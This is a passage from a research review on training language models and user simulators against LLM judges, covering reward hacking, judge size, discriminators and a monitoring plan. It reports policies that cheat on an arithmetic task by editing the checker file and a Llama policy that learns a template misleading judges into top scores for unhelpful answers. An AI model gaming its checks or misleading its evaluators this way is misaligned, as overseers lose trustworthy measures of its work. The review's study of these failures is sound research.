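Their story-writing experiment is the closest to the problem in dialogue, because the check was an LLM judge that picked the better of the model's story and a human one. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the judge's verdict alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. Adding the discriminator made the stories much more varied and closer to the human mix of styles. Their win rate against human stories, according to a different, stronger judge, rose from 2% to 22%, only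 slightly below the rate for training on the judge alone.

A KL penalty was a poor substitute for the discriminator. Even the strongest penalty Damani and colleagues tried left the stories less like human ones than the discriminator did, and it limited the win rate. They think this is because the penalty works token by token, while qualities such as tone belong to the whole story. A story can be ominous throughout without containing a word to which the reference model assigns a low probability.

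The discriminator also relied heavily on length when it read the full stories, and the policy's stories kept swinging between longer and shorter. The researchers solved this by having a language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. They also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%, so that it wouldn't get too far ahead of the policy. For a user simulator, summaries would have a drawback, since they would remove typing errors and odd punctuation along with the length cue.

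In a bug-fixing task, the check was a set of unit tests. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as human programmers' fixes. When the tests were the only reward, the model tended to rewrite the whole program.

The last task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. Trained on the check alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. With the discriminator, cheating spiked around step 30, then fell to about 1%, and the share of puzzles the model solved without cheating rose from 20% to 60%.

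The demonstrations for this puzzle came from OpenAI's o4-mini, not from people, and 10% of them contained cheating. The policy cheated only 1% of the time, so an exact discriminator would have pushed its cheating back up towards 10%. The mismatch was welcome here, but in a user simulator it would mean losing a habit that one in ten users has.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) used a discriminator simple enough to inspect, a logistic regression on eight features of a response: its length, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a language model, and the proportions of five topics. The demonstrations in the experiments came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not from humans as the title suggests.

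Training an SFT model against a fixed discriminator increased the average response from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Responses grew because the regression's coefficients gave longer ones higher scores. By the end of training, the discriminator scored a policy response above a demonstration in about 92% of random pairs. Refitting the discriminator during training kept responses near 650 tokens and lowered that share to about 46%. The model trained with refitting beat the original model in 85.8% of an LLM judge's decided comparisons, against 58.1% for the model trained against the fixed discriminator.

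Removing length from the features worked almost as well. Without it, the win rate was 83.7% with the fixed discriminator and 84.6% with the refitted one. Researchers can therefore remove a cue when they know a policy will exploit it, so retraining is most valuable for cues they haven't thought of.

A figure near 50% means less with this discriminator than with one that reads the full text. Wiliński and colleagues show that their discriminator can do no better than chance once the policy matches the demonstrations on the averages of the eight features, of their squares and of their pairwise products. Two sets of responses could match on all these averages and still be easy for any reader to tell apart.

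## Whether a larger or reasoning judge prevents the drift

Most of the judges that failed as rewards in the dialogue experiments had under 10 billion parameters, whereas Turing-RL's judge had 397 billion. The DailyDialog hacks also worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. The failed judges may therefore have been too weak, and a larger judge, or one that reasons before scoring, might prevent the drift.

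None of the dialogue experiments varied only the judge's size, but experiments on maths and on the quality of a chatbot's answers did. In those experiments, larger judges delayed or reduced reward hacking but didn't end it, and some reasoning judges led to policies that got excellent scores for useless answers.

### A strong judge in place of the truth

To find when a score stops reflecting the true quality of answers, researchers need to know that quality for thousands of answers at every stage of training, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost with a design that later studies still use. They take a large reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and define its scores as the true ("gold") ones. This model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from the labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. The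 researchers can then score the policy's answers with both models and track the gap between the two scores.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the smaller models, or proxies, had between 3 million and 3 billion. The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, they found that this curve fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

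$$R(d) = d\left(\alpha - \beta \log d\right)$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position and height of the peak:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

Larger proxies had a smaller β and about the same α. In an invented example where α is 1, a β of 0.5 makes the gold score peak at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. With β at 0.4, it peaks at 1.79, at a divergence of 20. A modestly better proxy therefore lets training go almost three times as far in KL divergence before the gold score starts to fall, but the score eventually falls for any β above zero. A KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

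Training the proxy on more comparisons also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the gold rewards and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. A curve of this shape fitted their experiments closely. When data is the limiting factor, doubling the maximum gain means quadrupling the logarithm. If 2pM is 1,000, it would have to grow to about a trillion.

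Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-generation models were too weak to learn to actively manipulate the proxy. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

### Larger judges delay the decline

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with current models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict these scores, then used each one as a judge to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

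The judges in the first set of experiments gave a score without reasoning first. On fixed test data, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often accept 80 as good agreement between human annotators.

Even so, every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking. Most eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, as in 2022. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, Liu and colleagues then tried a KL penalty, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and a rubric for each request, which was a list of criteria that the gold judge wrote. Rubrics raised the judge's agreement to 89.7, but neither remedy prevented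 the hacking.

Judge size made a clearer difference in Wang's maths experiments, which also compared model families. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge would have rejected earlier but accepted after 100 to 150 steps of training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Judge family | Smaller judges | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 98% (1.5B), 82% (3B) | 37% (7B) |
| Llama 3 | 83% (3B) | 67% (8B) |
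| OLMo 2 | 99% (1B) | 85% (7B) |

Within each model family the larger judge did better, but the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did about as badly as the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Parameter count is therefore a poor way to compare judges from different developers.

A judge can also be good enough to prevent damage without being useful. When Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on scores from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share of the policy's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, but the policy's accuracy was 61% before and after. With the correct answers as the reward instead, the same policy's accuracy rose by about 5 points, so it had room to improve.

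Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak and a strong judge on checklists for medical and science questions. They measured how often three frontier models all rejected the judge's decision that a policy had newly learned to satisfy a criterion. On medical questions, the weighted share of rejected decisions rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

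A better judge couldn't fix the checklists, which mostly rewarded completeness. Frontier models rated the medical answers without a checklist. By their ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale after training with the weak judge, and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. The stronger judge therefore removed more than half of the decline. Much of the rest probably came from the checklists, since the strong judge mostly applied them correctly.

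### Reasoning judges and misleading answers

Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges seemed at first to solve the problem. These judges had 4 or 8 billion parameters and wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. They were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, then with some reinforcement learning. For policies trained on these judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, instead of peaking and falling.

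The Llama policy had learned a template that misled the judge into giving high scores to answers that didn't do what the user asked. The researchers found this strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they read. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times and included warnings about this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder, mostly technical requests. Another version, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests. The policies that started from Qwen models did less well, so the starting model seems to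 affect how effective the learned trick is.

This is the kind of manipulation Gao and colleagues expected from more capable models, and a design like theirs can't detect it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, measures reward hacking by the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's score, with the stronger judge drawn from another model family, though it notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth. Both scores ended up high for Liu and colleagues' Llama policy, so the gap would have been small and training would have looked successful.

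The reasoning judges may have led to high gold scores because they had copied the gold judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained on these judges got high scores from them but low scores from the gold judge, as with non-reasoning judges. They conclude that a judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning to be effective, perhaps because that reasoning gives more detailed supervision. But a judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge will probably also make the same mistakes, so any trick that works on one is likely to work on both. Since the high gold scores came from misleading answers, copied weaknesses seem at least as plausible an explanation as more detailed supervision.

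Other evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge safer to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that gave only an answer with judges that thought first, in eight matched settings. The answer-only judges led to a higher peak in gold-rated quality in seven of them. By the end of training, policies had lost an average of 60 Elo points from their peak with answer-only judges and 130 with thinking judges. (A gap of 130 points means that the final policy would win about 32% of comparisons with its own best version, and a gap of 60 means about 41%.)

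The answer-only judges were trained with SFT and the thinking judges with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The result does fit Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning judges trained only with reinforcement learning also failed.

### Agreement on fixed data is a poor guide

Liu and colleagues' agreement figures would not have told anyone which judge to use. The table sets them beside what happened in training.

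| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, medium length | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, full length | 85.9 | Kept rising |
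| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, full length | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Three judges had almost the same agreement with the gold judge, about 86, but training on their scores led to three different outcomes. Training on scores from the judge with the highest agreement overall led to reward hacking.

Rare mistakes explain how this can happen. Suppose a judge overrates one type of answer, and the policy initially gives that type once in 10,000 answers. If the type is equally rare in Liu and colleagues' test set of 738 examples, there is about a 7% chance that the set contains any. Training samples at least 1,024 answers per step, so this type appears about once every ten steps or more often. GRPO reinforces it each time, which makes it more common in later steps. Training can therefore increase the answers the judge overrates most, even when they are too rare to show up in a test on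 ordinary answers.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this reasoning into a prediction. They studied judges that check maths answers, and a set of known flaws, each a type of empty or irrelevant answer that some judges accept as correct. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy produces the flaw}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

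A flaw's exposure is the number of rewarded examples of it that the policy can expect among the N answers in each training step at the start. Training exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited had the highest exposure, but it was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six. In two further runs, the judge accepted one flaw 90% of the time and another 61%, but training exploited the second one first because the policy produced it at least 3.6 times as often.

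The judges' ordinary accuracy did not predict exploitation. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each predictor ranked a flaw that training exploited above one it didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, exposure was right 97% of the time, and accuracy was right 38% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to accuracy, which has the same value for every flaw of a judge. But accuracy also failed to rank the judges. Training exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, and exploited the model that judge was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in one.

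These flaws were so rare in the original policy that the researchers had to plant them through SFT before training could find them. In dialogue, planting would hardly be necessary, because an assistant model already affirms what people say and asks clarifying questions all the time. If a judge overrates these habits even slightly, they will appear often enough to be rewarded from the first step. Blocking them one at a time may not help much. In four runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw with a rule, training exploited another. New hacks also appeared on DailyDialog after Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the old ones.

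Research on reward models also suggests that higher accuracy doesn't ensure a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can be misleading when the test answers differ from those the policy produces. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, tended to produce worse policies.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports better results when reward models are instead used to choose the best of several samples, where benchmark scores strongly predict performance. This makes sense because choosing among samples leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model mostly scores ordinary answers like those in the benchmark. A judge with good agreement on fixed data may therefore be safe for filtering a simulator's replies but not for training the simulator.

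### Several judges may share one weakness

A panel of judges is harder to mislead than a single judge, but by less than the number of judges suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 labelled items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

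$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

More accurate judges aren't necessarily better at catching one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes overlap more between models that are individually accurate, and between models from the same developer. The study didn't train a policy against the judges. Such training could make the overlap worse, since a policy that learns to exploit one judge may be exploiting a weakness they all share.

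The evaluations of HumanLM and Turing-RL also relied on a second judge, and a pattern that language models in general rate highly could mislead both judges. The human studies of the two models are more independent evidence, and they make it very unlikely that either model relies on a trick as blatant as the one Liu and colleagues found.

Some checks don't require a second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had a policy write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the checklist. During training, this measure had correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 with the scores of the three frontier models. When the policy was trained with the weak judge, the measure stopped improving at around the same time as those scores, while the weak judge's score kept rising. For a model that imitates people, the log-probability of real replies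 is a similar but more direct check, because people wrote the replies.

### From answer quality to human-likeness

Liu and colleagues measured how well a model answers requests. Their gold judge rewarded accuracy, helpfulness and following instructions, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a user simulator talks like a person. Only their results about judges in general apply here. A policy can learn to exploit mistakes by the judge that don't appear in the judge's test data, a larger judge may only delay this, and a second language model can make the same mistakes.

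A larger judge also doesn't fix the problem of the wrong target. It might notice that the reply joining A, B and C sounds odd, but it would lower the score for that only if its instructions asked about it.

We therefore expect that a much stronger judge with the same instructions would reduce the monologues and empty affirmations on DailyDialog, but that real replies would still become less probable. Repeating the experiment with judges of several sizes would test this.

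A gold-judge experiment could also be adapted to human-likeness by treating the replies of a model trained by SFT on real conversations as the "real" ones. Researchers could calculate the exact probability of any reply from this model. They could then train a second model on a judge's scores and measure how far its distribution moved from the first model's, without relying on another judge.

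## When a judge's score can stand in for human-likeness: the cases compared

The dialogue experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single one shows when a judge's score is safe to train on. The table compares them and includes the study of reasoning judges by Liu and colleagues, which looked at answer quality rather than human-likeness. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Case | Question for the judge | Judge / policy | SFT on human replies first | Limits on the reward | Independent yardstick | Outcome |
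|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Does it contain the real reply's meaning? | 3 / 3 | No | Filters and a length reward, which led to new hacks | Log-probability, people | Worse than the untrained model on both |
| HumanLM | Does it match the real reply's stance, emotion and content? | GPT-5 mini / 8 | No | Penalty for unsupported content | People comparing replies with their own; later, detectors | People's most frequent choice, but 1.4% passed the detectors |
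| Turing-RL | Which reply did the user write? | 397 / 8 | Yes | Cap, length penalty | People | 57% on chat and 50% on Reddit (SFT: 49% and 41%) |
| Similarity reward in the Turing-RL study | Does it match the real reply's content? | 397 / 8 | Yes | Penalties for length and unsupported content | People | 50% on chat and 52% on Reddit |
| Echo-N1, prompted judge | Did a person or an AI write this line? | Frontier model / smaller | Probably | None reported | The team's own reading | Reward rose, lines grew strange |
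| UserLM-2.0, rating judge | How natural is it, from 1 to 5? | 9 / 8 | Yes | None | Detectors | 14.0% passed (SFT: 68.2%) |
| UserLM-2.0, choosing judge | Which conversation is real? | 9 / 8 | Yes | None | Detectors | 24.5% passed |
| UserLM-2.0, fixed discriminator | Is it real? | 0.4 / 8 | Yes | None | Detectors | 11.3% passed |
| UserLM-2.0, retrained discriminator | Is it real? | 0.4 / 8 | Yes | Retraining every 25 steps | Detectors | 71.8% passed, but two of three detectors gave lower scores than after SFT |
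| Reasoning judges | How good is the answer? | 4–8 / 4–8 | – | None | Stronger judge, then reading the answers | Top scores for misleading answers |

The KL penalty can't explain these differences. Turing-RL and UserLM-2.0 gave it a weight of 0.001, and so did the DailyDialog experiment, according to its main text.

### Which conditions the cases support

Keeping the judge up to date has the best support. Gul and colleagues compared a fixed discriminator with a retrained one and changed little else, and the theory predicts their result, because a fixed classifier is just another fixed score. But this evidence covers only trained classifiers. None of the studies systematically updated a prompted judge, for example by adding the policy's latest replies to its prompt as labelled examples. Turing-RL comes closest, with a list of habits to penalise in its judge prompt that somebody presumably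 extended by hand.

The question put to the judge seems to matter less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues asked one judge model two different questions and started both policies from the same SFT checkpoint. On chat, asking which reply the user wrote worked better than asking about content, but on Reddit it did not. With UserLM-2.0's weaker judge, picking the real conversation worked better than rating one conversation at a time, but both did far worse than SFT alone. What the question leaves out could matter more. The DailyDialog judge ignored extra content, while the judge in the Turing-RL study's similarity reward penalised it, though the two experiments also differ in almost everything else.

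Starting from human data isn't enough to keep a policy human-like, since training against either of UserLM-2.0's prompted judges ruined a model that had learned from real users. It may not be necessary either, since HumanLM skipped this step and people still found its replies the most similar to their own. An SFT start is still worth having because it gives researchers the right baseline, which is much harder to improve on than an untrained assistant.

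Only Turing-RL capped its reward, and Wang and colleagues didn't report a run without the cap, so its effect is unknown, though the cap didn't stop the policy from overshooting on chat. A limit on the average would suit the aim of human-likeness better than a limit on each reply. Training could stop once the judge's mean rating reaches a tie, since any further rise would mean the judge prefers the policy's replies to real ones.

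The effect of judge strength can't be separated from the effects of the other conditions, because both runs with the 397-billion-parameter judge also started from an SFT model and used a length penalty. Size alone isn't sufficient, since Echo-N1's frontier judges failed.

Early stopping is harder to assess, because none of the dialogue studies used log-probability or human choice to decide when to stop judge training. Turing-RL may have benefited from stopping early by accident. Its batch size and number of examples imply only about 100 updates on the chat data, compared with 156 for UserLM-2.0 and 800 or 1,000 on DailyDialog. (The comparison is rough, since the updates weren't the same size.)

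Stopping early also helps only if the model improves first. If SFT had already made the model match people perfectly, the best place to stop would be step 0. A model that starts out as a polite assistant has more room to improve before it declines.

### Why Turing-RL and UserLM-2.0 disagree

Gul and colleagues write that their experiments show training on prompted judges harms naturalness, and they cite Turing-RL as an example of such training. But Wang and colleagues found that Turing-RL made replies harder to tell from a person's. In both studies, a judge saw generated text beside real text and had to say which was real.

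The most likely reasons for the disagreement are Turing-RL's much larger judge and its length penalty. The judge could also compare the replies with two to four of the user's earlier chat conversations.

The tasks differed too. Turing-RL's policy wrote one reply to a conversation in which every earlier line was real. UserLM-2.0 wrote up to six messages, each becoming part of the context for the next, so small oddities could build up. It was also under pressure to cover its task, which made it less natural even when no judge scored naturalness.

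Finally, people evaluated Turing-RL, while classifiers evaluated UserLM-2.0. A classifier trained on Turing-RL's replies might recognise most of them, and people might accept many of the UserLM-2.0 conversations that the classifiers rejected. Swapping the evaluation methods would be an easy test because neither simulator would need retraining. If the results still disagreed, the next step would be to add a length penalty to the 9-billion-parameter judge and measure how much of the damage disappeared.

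### What each yardstick misses

Suppose again that 40% of people give reply A, 35% give B and 25% give C. One policy gives A 98% of the time. Another copies people 90% of the time and produces nonsense otherwise. The table below assumes that human judges always reject nonsense and otherwise guess with 50/50 odds. Each policy's detector is the best possible one that reads a single reply at a time. Divergence is Jensen–Shannon, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

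| Policy | Log-probability of the real reply | Human win rate | Detector accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people | −1.08 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Mostly A | −2.77 | 50% | 79% | 0.23 |
| 10% nonsense | −1.19 | 45% | 55% | 0.04 |

As before, log-probability is much worse for the narrow policy, but the nonsense barely changes it. Log-probability alone therefore doesn't show whether a model's samples look bad or human. Per-token figures are also hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, so they work best for tracking one model through training.

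When people choose between replies, they reject nonsense, but their choices don't show whether a model's replies lack variety. An average win rate can also hide where a model fails. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people worked through a scripted negotiation, choosing between a human-written line and one from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Over 23 turns, the share who preferred the model's line ranged from 5% to 68%. Only about 19 people voted on each turn, but chance would rarely produce such a wide spread. Participants were asked which line fitted best, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that a line seemed human.

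A detector trained on a policy's own output can learn that the policy produces A too often. A general-purpose detector such as Pangram cannot detect this. Detectors also use any feature that separates human text from model text, including surface traces such as punctuation and message length. So high accuracy proves that a difference exists, but not that it would matter when testing an assistant.

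Researchers often evaluate with a second LLM judge because it's cheap, though it may miss the same things as the first. HumanLM and Turing-RL do this, as do Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*. They trained a model to write better descriptions of users for simulators to follow, using two 4-billion-parameter judges in training and GPT-5.4 mini in testing.

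### Measuring a whole population

Researchers have to compare many conversations at once to see missing variety. Mehri, Laban and colleagues did this for 24 simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations that real users had in WildChat. They gave each simulator the same goals as the real users.

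A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and gave feedback and background information. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behavior, and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

| Simulator | Divergence on coding | Divergence on writing |
|---|---|---|
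| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-Opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |

The distances measured for other real users are mostly sampling noise. Two samples of n conversations from the same population, sorted into k clusters, differ by about k/(4n) by chance, which is 0.025 here. On coding, even the best simulators are about nine times that distance from real users, and on writing they are further still. UserLM-8b probably looks closer to real users than it is, because it was trained on WildChat.

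HumanLM-Opinion is level with the best simulators on coding, yet it had the lowest pass rate of any simulator in the detector tests. Both results can be right because the descriptions leave out most of the exact wording, which detectors can use. A simulator could therefore make requests much as people do while sounding nothing like them. Embedding the raw conversations instead of the descriptions made every simulator look close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

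Some of the gap comes from a lack of variety, which adding another model can reduce. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226. Gemini rarely produced the terse, businesslike messages of some real users and added too many thanks and greetings. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in 100,000 paired dialogues. Models were better at simulating people who already wrote like the model, so a decent average could come mostly from those people.

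Population measures can also miss faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users and checked which evaluation scores fell. The faults included approving broken work, stopping too early, pursuing the wrong goal and favouring one of the agents under test. No set of metrics from four earlier studies detected more than six of the ten, and the behavioural index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the metrics.

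Two faults raised some scores. The first was cutting conversations short. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real users do, so this fault brought the population closer to the human average. The new population metrics did not detect it, and only a check on individual conversations did. The second fault was approving broken work. The best metric in VISTA, one of the older sets, scored the population with this fault above the sound one about 99% of the time.

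The new metrics also had trouble when only some simulated users had the fault. The best population metric preferred the sound population every time when all the simulated users approved broken work, but only 45% of the time when half of them did. One error can partly cancel another in an average, so recording each behaviour separately is safer than relying on a combined score. Gul and colleagues add that every average can match even when no single conversation is usable, for example if half of the conversations only sound natural and the other half only cover the task.

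### Auditing a judge before training

Researchers can look for some of a judge's weaknesses before training starts. Lyu and colleagues did this with exposure, the score that predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. They sampled 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one training run generates, to measure how often the policy produced each flaw.

They also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In nine of them, the flaw predicted from exposure was the first to be exploited, and the exploitation began within the predicted range of steps. The timing is predictable because a flaw seems to need a certain amount of reinforcement before its frequency rises sharply. In the main runs, exploited flaws had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by that point.

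Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When the judge rejects most of the answers in a group, GRPO gives a large advantage to any answer that gets through. Taking this into account gives a slightly better predictor:

$$\text{expected advantage} = \frac{p\,(a - q)}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here p is how often the policy produces the flaw, a is how often the judge accepts the flaw, and q is how often the judge accepts the policy's answers overall. For a flaw with p = 0.05 and a = 0.6, the score is 0.05 on hard problems with q = 0.2, so training reinforces the flaw. On easy problems with q = 0.65, the score is about −0.005, so training slightly discourages it. The score ranked exploited flaws above unexploited ones 99% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure.

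The evidence comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and 14 flaws that the researchers had planted. The prediction also covers only the first flaw. In several runs, a different flaw, which the judge accepted more often, took over later.

The audit must be adapted for dialogue, because judges usually give grades and the suspicious habits are often normal in moderation. A reasonable approach would be to sample a group of replies to each context from the SFT model and count habits such as opening with an affirmation, asking questions, copying earlier lines and listing alternatives. The equivalent of expected advantage is a habit's frequency multiplied by how many standard deviations above their group's average replies with that habit score. Counting the same habits in real replies gives the human rate.

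Suppose people and the SFT model both open 10% of replies with an affirmation, and the judge scores those replies half a standard deviation above the group average. Multiplying the 10% rate by that half-point advantage gives 0.05, so training will push the model's rate above 10%, even though it already matched people's. If the model had started at 5%, training would at first move it closer to people's rate, but nothing in the reward would stop it at 10%.

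Imitation is probably a hard task in this sense, since even HumanLM averaged only 13 points out of 100. A habit that reliably earns a few points would stand out in most groups. But the audit covers only the habits someone thought to count, so the training run still needs monitoring.

### A monitoring plan for one training run

Suppose a team has trained an 8-billion-parameter user simulator with SFT on real chats. The team now plans to train it for 150 steps with GRPO against a large prompted judge that decides which of two replies the user wrote.

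Before starting, the team sets aside two groups of users whose conversations are not in the training data. It uses 1,000 real replies from one group for regular checks and saves the other group for the end, because choosing among many saved versions with the same replies would eventually favour a version that fits them by luck. The team leaves typing errors and one-word replies in both sets because the simulator should reproduce them.

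At step 0 and every 25 steps after that, the team records:

- **The judge's mean rating** on the 1,000 held-out contexts, where 4 is a tie with the real replies.
- **The mean log-probability per token of the real replies.** If the model thinks first, the team averages each reply's probability over several thoughts before taking the logarithm.
- **Repetition.** The model writes eight replies to each of 200 contexts, at the temperature the simulator will use in practice. The team counts how many pairs of replies to the same context mean the same thing.
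- **The accuracy of a fresh detector**, trained on the model's latest replies and real ones, then tested on replies it hasn't seen.
- **The rate of each habit from the audit**, next to the human rate. Reply length belongs on this list.

The team also decides in advance to stop the run if the judge's rating is rising while the log-probability per token is more than 0.05 below its starting value at two checks in a row. A drop of 0.05 per token makes a 20-token reply almost three times less probable. If the change varies between replies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error over 1,000 replies is 0.016, so a drop this large is unlikely to be noise. The team will also stop if the mean rating is clearly above 4, even if the log-probability looks fine.

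The log might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Judge's rating | Log-probability | Pairs with the same meaning | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | −2.10 | 20% | 62% |
| 25 | 3.6 | −2.08 | 21% | 61% |
| 50 | 3.8 | −2.11 | 23% | 62% |
| 75 | 4.0 | −2.19 | 31% | 68% |
| 100 | 4.2 | −2.35 | 42% | 75% |

The log-probability crosses the limit at step 75 and is still falling at step 100, so the team stops training at step 100 and goes back to the version from step 50. Going by the judge's score alone, the team would have picked step 100. The rise in repetition suggests that the policy has narrowed. If temperature correction doesn't bring the log-probability at step 100 back to about −2.10, the team should read a sample of replies and look for a new habit to add to its list.

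Finally, the team should run a human test of the step-50 version and the SFT model, using the untouched users. Wang and colleagues paid about $2,880 for 3,600 choices, so 600 choices for each model would cost roughly $960 in total and give each win rate a margin of about 5 points. The team should also simulate 500 whole conversations with each model and compare their behaviour with that of real users. Using 50 clusters for this comparison would keep the divergence due to chance to about 0.025. With 500 clusters it could reach 0.25, as large as Gemini's gap on coding. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators ranked almost the same with either number of clusters. If the step-50 version isn't closer to people than the SFT model on these checks, the team should keep the SFT model.
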